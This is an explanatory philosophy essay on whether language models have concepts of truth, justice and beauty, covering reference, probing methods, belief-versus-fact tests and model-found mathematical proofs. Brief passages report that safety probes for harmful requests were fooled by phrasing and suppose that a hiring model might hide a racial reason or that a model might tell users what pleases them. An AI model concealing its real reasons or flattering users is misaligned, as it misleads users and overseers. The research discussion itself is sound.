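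Green doubts Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. A person who calls a beach ball red may be looking at it, and a person who writes an apology may be sorry. Green also objects that Koch's account covers only names and words for kinds of thing. Nobody introduced "all" or "perhaps" by pointing at an example and naming it. Koch has since defended the original account against Green. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a different position from both, denying that models belong to human chains of communication but accepting that their outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

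Gareth Evans, who formulated the generality constraint, had a theory of names that suggests a more modest role for models. Some speakers are producers, who deal directly with the thing named and can add to what the community knows about it. Others are consumers, who rely on information from producers. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". A language model trained on text would be a consumer of every name it uses. But Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, so applying his theory to models means dropping that condition.

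Ruth Millikan's theory of language needs less adjustment to apply to language models. She compares words to other things that survive because they are useful. Speakers keep reproducing a word because it has helped them and their hearers, and each new use gets its meaning from this history rather than from the speaker's state of mind. An ant's trail is not part of this history, because the usefulness of words did not cause it. A language model's output arguably is, since the patterns that made the word useful to people also explain why the model produces it.

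All these theories make it easy for a model's words to have meaning, and Søgaard thinks theories that rely on history alone make it too easy. Two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked doors with slamming and the other because it has linked them with Benny. Their words have the same history, but the first model seems to understand "door" better. A model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would also have the right history.

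Søgaard also criticises the view, which Butlin held in 2021, that only chatbots can refer to things outside text. On that view, if further training left a model's weights unchanged, two identical copies of the model would differ in whether they understood language. After comparing five positions, Søgaard defends a sixth, that a word's link to the world can depend both on structure inside the model and on history outside it. Colour words may depend more on structure, and proper names more on history. This mixed view suits the question about concepts better than inheritance alone does, because history can determine what a model's words are about, but having a concept of that subject also requires something inside the model.

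### Meaning without anything to refer to

Premise 3 is that there are no concepts without aboutness. Inferentialists, who think a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning, need not accept this. The word "and" doesn't stand for any object, and Søgaard quotes Piantadosi and Hill's remark that many meaningful terms have "no discernible referent at all". If a role in reasoning is enough for meaning, a model that draws the right conclusions from sentences containing "and" means what people mean by it.

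Hattiangadi and Schoubye are willing to grant this account of logical words but think it fails for models. The rule that "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true has the same structure as an electronic switch that turns on only when both inputs are on, and the switch is not thinking about conjunction. They argue that a pattern of inference amounts to "and" only if the things it joins are already statements, and that a model's outputs are not. Søgaard's standard for having a model of the world suggests a reply. The structure must cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, which is why a water clock does not understand time. The switch has a single pattern, while a model's "and" is connected to "or", "unless", "because" and thousands of other words. More connections leave fewer possible interpretations, though, as the diaries show, there may always be more than one.

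Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, use the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which grounds meaning in the norms that language users share instead of in a match between words and the world. They suggest that for models truth can be understood as consensus, shaped partly by training on people's ratings. That gives "true" a meaning without requiring a link to the world, but if truth were simply what raters agreed on, the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains would become true once enough raters believed it.

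### Truth, justice and beauty

Examples like coconuts, bats and dogs favour the sceptic because a parent can teach those words by pointing. Pointing isn't enough to teach a child what justice means. A parent can point at a slice of cake, but the child will not see what is unfair about it without some explanation of who got what and why. People seem to learn such words largely from talk, by hearing others accuse, excuse and apologise. The octopus is therefore at less of a disadvantage in learning them. If A and B argued by telegraph over who should get the last crate of supplies, the octopus would have access to every reason and apology they sent, and would lack only contact with the crate and the experience of their hunger.

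This means that "justice" may need little grounding beyond what the ordinary words around it already have. Premise 2 still bears on abstract words, though, because arguments about justice mention wages, promises and blows. If a model's word "wages" is not about wages, neither is its verdict on whether wages are just.

The sceptic can answer that people learn "justice" and "beauty" not from talk alone but also by being wronged, corrected and moved. Post-trained models are corrected too, though this may only teach them what their raters approve of. Being wronged is different from being corrected, but it is doubtful that every speaker needs that experience, since someone who has never suffered an injustice can still understand the word. A community in which nobody had ever been wronged, however, would probably have no use for it. That fits Evans's division of labour, in which some people know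 injustice at first hand and others, perhaps including models, rely on their reports.

The three words depend on different premises. "True" has an unusually simple rule, associated with the logician Alfred Tarski: "The rice is cooked" is true if and only if the rice is cooked. Text shows people using this rule in both directions, going from a statement to the claim that it is true and back again. The rule makes "true" depend on the other words in the statement, so a model that calls the sentence true is talking about rice only if its word "rice" is about rice. Inherited reference is most plausible for names and everyday nouns such as "rice". That leaves Shanahan's complaint that a model has nothing to check its statements against, which is a form of premise 1. The complaint has some force against a base model, but much less against a system that can look things up or run a program and revise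 its answer.

For justice, the dispute depends on premise 3. Koch's chains fit the word poorly because it has no agreed sample from which someone could have introduced it, as someone might have introduced "gold". Much of its meaning seems to come from its place in reasoning: which differences between people count, what a victim can demand, what a wrongdoer owes. If that is enough for a concept, text is a good place to learn it. A sceptic has to say why it isn't enough, and might argue that communities with different standards could reason with the word in the same way, or that a verdict of injustice is empty if it never moves anyone to object.

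For beauty, premise 2 matters most. If "beautiful" is about features that people tend to admire, such as proportion or colour, then text and pictures can convey much of what it is about. If it is about a felt pleasure, the problem of the diaries is harder to solve. Two communities could write the same praise of the same sunsets and feel different things, and their photographs would be the same too, so adding photographs would not reveal the difference. A model could still inherit the word and use it for whatever the people around it feel, much as someone blind from birth can talk about red. A sceptic such as Burton can accept that and say that the model, like Green's speaker of Swahili, uses the word correctly without knowing what it is about.

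## What would show that a model represents a concept

A model's words may inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, but to have a concept of justice, the model also needs something inside it that functions as that concept. Researchers usually look for this with a linear probe. Even if a probe using only the model's internal states correctly sorts 99 out of 100 reports of just and unjust decisions, the model may well not represent justice.

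### What a probe may be picking up

If most of the unjust decisions came from court reports and most of the just ones from company newsletters, the probe could succeed by detecting the topic. It could also detect a few telltale words, such as "bribe", or the author's tone, because people tend to write angrily about injustice.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for harmful requests had mainly learned how such requests are phrased. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on requests like those in their training data. The team then made harmful requests harmless without changing their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed most of them as harmful, but made far fewer mistakes once the team reworded the harmless requests. This counts against the probes more than against the models, since a model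 may represent harmfulness even if a probe trained on badly matched examples learns an easier cue.

A probe may also work out information that the model does not represent. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), illustrate this with the model trained on Othello moves. If its internal states had recorded only the list of moves, a probe that had learned the rules of Othello could still have worked out the position of every disc, even though the model had no representation of the board. Similarly, a powerful probe could learn from labelled examples that judges shouldn't take bribes, and apply this to states that recorded only who paid whom.

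Researchers prefer small, simple probes. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but an adult may also be able to follow clues that a child can't. Likewise, when a simple probe succeeds, the rest of the model could probably use the same information. When it fails, the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't extract.

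### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a model's internal states represent a property, and gives a test for each. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the states to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

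A probe tests for information, which has a standard mathematical definition:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z before observing the internal state h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterwards. If half the trials in a collection are fair, H(Z) is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. Suppose a probe always gives the right label a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and H(Z | h) cannot be greater than this. The states therefore contain at least about 0.85 bits of information about whether a trial was fair. But the probe could get the same result by detecting only mentions of money, if every rigged trial and no fair one happened to mention it.

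Controlled pairs make such shortcuts less likely. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They used sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two passages from each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, Jake says "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and Sarah says "I need the followers to see this". Both sentences are about followers, but only Jake is being ambitious. The probes did well above chance at almost every layer of the models tested.

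Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by erasing it and seeing whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a model that, when continuing "the man with the children", gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If erasing the difference between singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model starts writing "was" instead, its performance may have suffered, but not in a way that involves singular and plural. Researchers should also run probes for other properties before and after the erasure, to check that they erased only what they meant to. For example, erasing the difference between fair and rigged trials should make a model worse at judging whether a conviction ought to stand, but it should still be able to identify the defendant.

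Steering tests whether the model uses the information by changing it instead of removing it. A clear effect from either method is better evidence than a probe alone, but finding no effect proves little. Yetman gives the example of a house that burns down after a kitchen fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. A model may likewise hold the same information in two places, so erasing one copy has no effect.

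Harding illustrates error with BERT, an early language model, and the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT wrongly classifies the sentence as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that an internal state has marked "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift that state towards "noun" and leave the rest alone. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the state was in error. This test can locate the source of a mistake, which can't be identified from a wrong answer alone. A model that calls a rigged trial fair may have misclassified the trial, or it may have classified it correctly but agreed with a user who thinks it was fair. Correcting the model's internal classification of the trial would fix the answer only in the first case.

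Yetman doesn't think a theory of representation needs the condition about error, because errors in a representation need not cause failures. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would. This is a fair point about representations in general, but a thinker can apply a concept of justice wrongly, so a test for that concept has to allow for mistakes, including harmless ones.

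Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any part of the city to any other, and a representation should be similarly useful across different tasks. Researchers who find a direction that separates fair from unfair trials should therefore test whether it also separates fair from unfair wages, wills and bedtimes.

### Trials and meals

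Consider four sentences, two about trials and two about meals:

- Fair trial: "The judge heard both sides and then gave a verdict."
- Rigged trial: "The judge took a bribe and then gave a verdict."
- Well-cooked meal: "The cook took the fish off the heat in time and served it."
- Spoiled meal: "The cook left the fish on the heat too long and served it."

Imagine two toy models, P and Q, whose internal states each consist of two numbers. We make a topic probe by subtracting the average state for the meals from the average state for the trials, which gives the direction (4, 0) in both models. We make a verdict probe by subtracting the state for the rigged trial from the state for the fair one, which gives (0, 2).

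| Sentence | State in P | Verdict score in P | State in Q | Verdict score in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair trial | (5, 4) | 8 | (5, 4) | 8 |
| Rigged trial | (5, 2) | 4 | (5, 2) | 4 |
| Well-cooked meal | (1, 4) | 8 | (1, 3) | 6 |
| Spoiled meal | (1, 2) | 4 | (1, 3) | 6 |

The topic probe gives both trials a score of 20 and both meals a score of 4. It separates trials from meals perfectly but can't tell a fair trial from a rigged one. Its success therefore wouldn't show that the model has a concept of justice, even if someone had labelled the trials "justice" and the meals "not justice". The democracy probe that Abdelwahab and colleagues built may have a similar problem, since it detects whether democracy is present in a passage. A model could represent that a passage is about democracy without representing whether the election it describes was democratic.

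In both models, the verdict probe separates the fair trial from the rigged one. In P, it also scores the well-cooked meal the same as the fair trial and the spoiled meal the same as the rigged one, so it has found only a general difference between things going well and going badly. In Q, it gives both meals the same middling score, which is closer to a judgement of justice. We needed the meals, which have nothing to do with justice, to see this difference between the models.

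Even in Q, the probe might be detecting bribery, lawbreaking or the author's disapproval. More sentences could separate these from injustice. One could describe a trial that is lawful but unfair because the law bars the defendant's relatives from giving evidence. In others, the author could praise a judge for taking a bribe or complain about a fair acquittal. If the scores still followed the fairness of the trial, and the same direction also distinguished fair from unfair wages and divisions of cake, it would be much harder to explain the scores by anything but justice. Steering the model along this direction would then show whether the model used it when giving its own verdicts.

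### Four standards for beliefs

Truth allows more demanding tests, because researchers know the right answers to many factual questions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for an internal state that works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The standards were written for beliefs about what is true, and some suit justice and beauty better than others.

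Accuracy means that the internal state should mostly mark true statements as true and false ones as false, on subjects the model has had a good chance to learn. This is required because true beliefs should help explain why a model does well. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But true statements on settled questions also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe may pick up one of those properties instead of truth.

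For justice, the settled questions are those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is just to jail someone known to be innocent. The just answer to these questions is also the popular one, which makes it harder to tell whether a model's internal state tracks justice or popular opinion. Old defences of slavery provide a partial test. An internal state that tracked the writer's approval would class slavery as just when the model read them, but one that tracked what most people think today would class it as unjust and pass the test. For beauty, it is doubtful that there are enough settled cases. Researchers can compare an internal state with people's ratings, but this measures how well it predicts those people's taste.

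Coherence requires logically consistent answers that don't change with the wording. A state that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Testers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a state that marked both "even" and "odd" as true would be incoherent. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that coherence is not enough, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also pass.

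Consistency is the standard that carries over best to justice. People who disagree about inheritance tax can still agree that a verdict on it should not depend on whether the heir is called Ann or Bob. Beauty has fewer rules of this kind. One is that if a first sonnet is more beautiful than a second, and the second more beautiful than a third, the first should be more beautiful than the third. But someone who finds a melody beautiful and a poem beautiful can dislike the poem set to that melody without being inconsistent.

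Uniformity means that one method of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because a uniform state would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. A lack of uniformity is harder to interpret when the concept is justice. Some people think fair punishment depends on what someone deserves, and fair healthcare on what they need. A model with a separate direction for each might have learned justice as those people understand it. There is even less reason to expect a single direction for the beauty of faces, sunsets and mathematical proofs.

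The standard of use resembles Harding's condition, but it is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. A belief's effect depends on what else the system is doing, and true beliefs are useful to both an honest adviser and a liar. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, the model was probably using that state.

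A comparable test for justice would take the model's internal state as it reads about a fair trial and steer it towards injustice. The model should then recommend an appeal or say that the defendant is owed something, while still giving the same account of what happened in court. A test for beauty might steer the model as it edits a poem and check whether this changes which of two verses it keeps. A change only in the adjectives it uses to review the poem would be weaker evidence that the state guided its judgement.

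### What a model's answers can show

Most people who judge what a chatbot understands can see only its answers. Consistent answers across many reworded and unfamiliar cases show that it isn't just guessing or reacting to one phrase, but they may not show which rule it is following. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils. Testing it on a pointy-eared dog would distinguish between the two rules. For justice, the equivalent test is a case in which the just decision is illegal or unpopular.

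Budding also describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier scored well and the fault went unnoticed.

Language models can similarly do well because they have read so much. Whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five others is a standard question in moral philosophy, and many texts give both the verdict and the reasons for it, which a model could simply reproduce. As with the program that looked up how far an object falls, the remedy is to test cases that the stored answers don't cover. Yetman reports that Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired the numerical codes for colours with their names, then tested it on colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. The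 figure was 36 percent when they shifted all the codes systematically, so that the pairings were unlikely to appear in any text, and 13 percent when they scrambled the codes at random. The model must have been using the relations between the colours, since it could hardly have memorised the shifted codes.

Researchers could run a similar test for justice by describing an invented island where people pay each other in salt and owe a share to whoever repairs the sea wall, then asking the model who has been cheated. It would be hard to explain a good answer as memory of a particular text, though the model could still be applying a familiar pattern of blame.

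A model's own answer is weak evidence of whether it has a concept of justice. A yes may only echo its training text, as may a claim that a sonnet moved it, and a no may reflect what its developers trained it to say. Researchers can give people a reason to be honest by letting them choose one of two statements and paying them a dollar if it turns out to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't receive the dollar, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money anyway. They also warn that a model used for hiring might reject someone because of race and give a different reason. Nor does a denial show that the concept is missing, since a four-year-old who complains about her brother's slice of cake would probably have nothing to say about whether she has a concept of fairness.

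### Whether behaviour settles the matter

Some philosophers think that looking inside a model is at most a useful shortcut. Interpretationism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour and that behaviour is complex enough. Its internal states don't directly matter. Applied to concepts, this would mean that a model has a concept of justice if crediting it with one best explains what it says and does across a wide range of cases. One argument for this view is that people successfully explained one another's behaviour for thousands of years without examining anyone's brain.

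Yetman argues that behaviour can't settle whether a system has a representation. Suppose Maha is at work and is asked to pick up her children from a school she has never driven to from work, and she later arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road or turned right whenever she could. An interpretationist can reply that this is only one trip. If we close some roads and start her from different places, the three explanations soon predict different behaviour.

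The two sides still disagree about an imaginary system that stores an answer to every possible question about justice. A strict interpretationist has to treat it like any other system that behaves the same way, while Yetman would say it only looks things up. No real model could store that many answers, so this disagreement matters less for chatbots than for the theory of concepts.

Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside models partly because there was so little in models' behaviour to interpret. In 2024, they could say that models did no long-term planning. Agents built on language models now divide a programming job into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, so an interpretationist has much more behaviour to interpret.

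Goldstein and Levinstein see instability as potentially the most serious problem for interpretationism about models. If a slight change in the question reverses a model's verdict on the same trial, no single view of justice explains both answers. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. If the second reply is right, the model's verdicts on trials are better evidence of what it expects users to like than of what it considers just.

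## What truth is and how models handle the difference between true and believed

Someone with even a minimal concept of truth follows Tarski's rule. For example, they accept that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Arai and Tsugawa trace the idea to Aristotle, who held that it is true "to say of what is that it is".

Under the rule, "it is true that snow is white" adds nothing to "snow is white". The word "true" is still useful because it lets a juror endorse everything a witness said without repeating the whole testimony. Deflationists think the concept of truth serves no purpose beyond this kind of convenience, while correspondence theorists think a statement is true because it matches the facts. Both groups accept the rule, so we can ask whether a model follows it without first deciding which group is right.

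### Properties that usually go with truth

Truth is different from being widely believed, likely to be written, well supported or sincerely said. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. It is also widely believed, but for many other statements, what people widely believe doesn't match the facts.

A text predictor is trained most directly on what people are likely to write, which is not always true. For decades people have repeated that Einstein failed mathematics at school, although he did not. A sentence can also be true when no one has ever written it, such as one giving the exact number of leaves on a particular oak this morning, which nobody counted. *Why language models hallucinate* divides plausible pieces of text into valid ones and errors. The errors include "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", a title that GPT-4o invented for the computer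 scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and that sounds like a dissertation in the field.

A statement can be widely believed and still be false. In 1400, nearly everyone with an opinion on the matter believed that the Sun went round the Earth, and they were wrong. What people believe also differs from what they write. Almost everyone believes that spoons don't melt in cold soup, but hardly anyone has had a reason to write it down.

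Good support is harder to separate from truth, because evidence is how we find out what is true. Suppose someone puts an innocent man's fingerprints on a knife and bribes two witnesses. The jury has good reason to think he is guilty, but he isn't. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) uses the example of a statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A laboratory might report this after measuring it with a calibrated instrument, while a model might write it because such reports usually contain numbers like that. If the sample does contain 3.2 mg, both statements are true, but only the laboratory's has good support.

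Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on whether the speaker is sincere. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Unknown to him, the comrade has moved there, and the captors find him, so the prisoner has told the truth while trying to lie. An honest witness can also say something false, for example by picking the wrong man out of a line-up.

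### The proposal that truth is consensus

Arai and Tsugawa argue that truth for a language model is consensus. They start from the claim that a text-only model has contact with the world only through its training text, people's ratings of its answers and the conversation it is having. People can change all three at will. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to hold that they are. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that such a model's statements are correct if the people it talks to accept them, and that matching the facts is the wrong standard. On their view, a low rating works like the disapproval a speaker meets after breaking a rule of the language.

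The mathematics of training on ratings makes this view tempting. Developers first train a second network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. For a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

L = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a rater prefers a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth. If the reward model scores the falsehood 3 and the truth 1, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores them the other way round, the loss is about 2.13. Training therefore pushes the reward model to score the falsehood higher, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. The formula takes account of which answer people chose, and truth matters only so far as it influenced their choice.

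But this fact about training doesn't imply that truth for a model is consensus. Editing the sentences about apples would change the model's answers without changing any apples. Arai and Tsugawa write that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model. This is hard to reconcile with their proposal, because by their account a community that agreed on the edited text wouldn't have distorted anything.

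Someone who defines truth as what people accept can instead define it as what they ought to accept by their own standards. Brandom, whose theory Arai and Tsugawa build on, distinguishes "what is done" from "what is correct or ought to be done". On this view, raters who prefer a falsehood have broken a norm of their own practice, so a whole community can be wrong. But ratings record only what raters did prefer, so if truth is what they ought to have preferred, training on ratings no longer explains how a model could acquire that standard.

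Even if truth is not consensus, a model might use "true" to mean whatever informed people accept. It could still call the story about Einstein false, because biographers agree that it is. To show that a model's concept of truth goes beyond consensus, researchers would need cases in which it recognises a truth that informed people do not yet accept. A more basic test is whether it can distinguish what is true from what one particular person believes.

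### Tests of belief against fact

In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, the model reads a statement of the form "I believe that X" and must answer the question "Do I believe that X?" with yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said so. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 percent of the time when X was true, but only 64.4 percent of the time when X was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

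These failures arose mainly with the user's own false beliefs, which the models tended to correct instead of acknowledging. A model that took truth to be whatever the user believed would have accepted the falsehoods. An inability to tell true statements from false ones does not explain the failures, since the newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) did so with an average accuracy of more than 91 percent, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025). The newer models also had little trouble with other people's false beliefs. When the sentence began "Mary believes that", they lost only 1.6 percent in accuracy if Mary was wrong.

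In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) ran the same task on ten openly available models, including several from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family, and changed the verb. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points less accurate when X was true than when it was false.

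Nguyen and Salim think the models often answer whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it, an error they call task confusion. This could explain the reversal. Doubting a truth is a mistake, so a model that checks the facts will tend to answer "no" when asked whether the user doubts something true. Asking whether someone believes something easily turns into asking whether they are right to believe it, because belief, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) puts it, has "a special standard of correctness: truth".

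The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When X was false and the reasoning mainly checked the facts, the final answer was right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for other kinds of reasoning. To find out whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts. For "believe" and three similar expressions, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent. Requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37.2 percent. The models therefore mostly had trouble choosing which question to answer, though they still got about one in five false beliefs wrong when told not to check facts.

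Nguyen and Salim also reduced how much the attention mechanism inside the models carried over from the words of the claim while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on questions about the user's false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent, while accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 percent. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects.

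Models have more trouble working out what someone believes when the text doesn't state it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 openly available models on stories that only imply what a character knows. Only 34 percent of the models were sensitive to the character's knowledge, and people were more sensitive than the models. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks..." than after "John looks in the...". The effect in people was no larger than in many of the models, so people could in principle have learned it from language alone. Writers seem to choose "thinks" partly because the thought may be wrong, so ordinary text carries some information about the difference between belief and fact.

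Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so their figures may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. A rerun of a different test, on tracking who knows what in a conversation, found that *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*. The 2025 and 2026 results suggest that models can usually separate a stated belief from a fact, but not reliably when the user holds the belief or the model has to infer it. These results can't show whether a model separates truth from expert agreement, because informed people already reject the falsehoods in the belief-against-fact test.

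### Proofs that nobody had written

In mathematics, some statements were true before experts accepted them. In October 2026, models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the problem is to find out whether any combination of true and false values for n variables makes a logical expression true. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a million billion when n is 50.

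The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a version in which the expression is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed number δ greater than zero for which no method can solve the hardest cases in fewer than 2^(δn) steps. Refuting it required a method that takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps for every positive δ, however small, once n is large enough. Such a running time is written 2^o(n).

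Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives such a method. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both companies also produced versions in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

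No one could have learned this result by running programs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version of the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

The existing literature was also a poor guide, because researchers had for years used the hypothesis, or a stronger version called SETH, as a working assumption. One paper that Anthropic cites shows that no algorithm can be much faster than the known ones at measuring how far two strings of text differ "unless SETH is false". A system that could only report what informed people accepted would have had no basis for rejecting the hypothesis. These proofs therefore refute the simple consensus view that a model can't get beyond what people already agree on.

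Someone who ties truth to a community's norms has a better answer, which is that mathematicians had long agreed on what counts as a proof, and the refutation followed from those rules before anyone noticed it. But anyone who gives this answer must accept that a community can be wrong about what its own rules imply, and that a model can discover the error. It is then hard to see how the model's standard in mathematics differs from a mathematician's.

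For the earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's model found the arguments first, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalised them in Lean, a proof checker. This order counts against the sceptical view that the model only produces plausible arguments and Lean supplies the standard by rejecting the bad ones. The arguments were already good enough to formalise, and plausibility alone would rarely achieve that. If a proof had 1,000 steps and each independently had a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole proof would be right about once in 23,000 attempts.

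Lean might still have influenced the model during training, if developers rewarded it for proofs that the checker accepted. That would explain where the model got its standard for proofs, but it wouldn't show that only the checker has that standard. Students also learn what a proof is partly by having a teacher mark their work.

Reynolds's account helps separate what the model contributes from what Lean adds. A model working alone has standards it learned from training text, which includes mathematics that people have already checked and corrected. A model connected to Lean can also detect and repair new mistakes. Reynolds calls this ability corrective control and attributes it to the whole system of model and tools.

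Lean also checks only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement means what they intended. If a researcher defined "fast" carelessly, Lean would accept a flawless proof of the wrong claim. Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the announced result and found the statement correct, though its bound is somewhat weaker than the announced one and still refutes the hypothesis. A system for which "true" meant only "accepted by Lean" would have no reason to make that comparison. A good test of whether models' concept of truth goes beyond the checker would be to give them verified proofs of subtly wrong statements and ask whether the original claim is now known to be true.

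### Where nothing can check the answer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if it is easy to tell whether an attempt succeeded, as with a formal proof. In their first tests of open-ended research, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected.

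This is roughly what we would expect if models relied on checkers for their standard of truth. But reviewers can reject a paper in which every sentence is true, because the question is dull or the experiment can't answer it. Failing at research is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a concept of truth. It would be better evidence if a model made more false statements, or was worse at noticing them, on subjects where no one could check its work.

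Some claims can be checked more thoroughly than others. The proof assistant Lean can determine whether a formal proof is valid. Tests can show that a program works on the inputs they cover, but it may fail on the next one. Historians depend on whichever records survived. By tomorrow, no one will be able to find out how many leaves an oak had this morning. People apply the same concept of truth in all these cases. They can think that a guess about the leaves is right or wrong even though nobody will ever know which, so truth can't be the same as passing a check, just as it can't be the same as consensus.

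Reynolds predicts that each way of checking will improve only the kinds of answer it applies to. Access to records should help with questions that the records can answer, while training on people's preferences should make answers read better before it makes them more accurate. On this account, practice with Lean should do little for a model's answers about medieval trade. If it did make a model more accurate on such unrelated subjects, that would be evidence against the account and would suggest that the model had learned something more general about getting things right.

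No program can check judgments about justice or beauty the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. A program can check whether two employees receive the same pay, but not whether one's longer experience justifies a higher wage. It can count the syllables in a sonnet, but not determine whether the sonnet is beautiful. If raters are wrong about how Einstein did at school, a school report can show it. Philosophers disagree about what could show that raters are wrong about justice or beauty, and some doubt that there is any fact for the raters to get wrong.

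## Why predicting text can teach a model to separate true from false

A base model learns only to predict the next token, without proof checkers or raters, and nobody labels the sentences in its training text true or false. Shanahan inferred from this that the model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way those mechanisms could become sensitive to something close to truth.

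The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Suppose a text begins by claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that detects that this is false can give a higher probability to the claim that the Earth is flat than it would after accurate text. Working out whether a text is truthful therefore improves the model's predictions, and training favours whatever improves them.

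### Whether falsehoods cluster

Ravfogel and colleagues checked the hypothesis on 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. Among events with a definite label, 2.09 percent were "certain-false". If these events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044 percent of the time (0.0209²). The actual rate was 0.09 percent, about twice as high.

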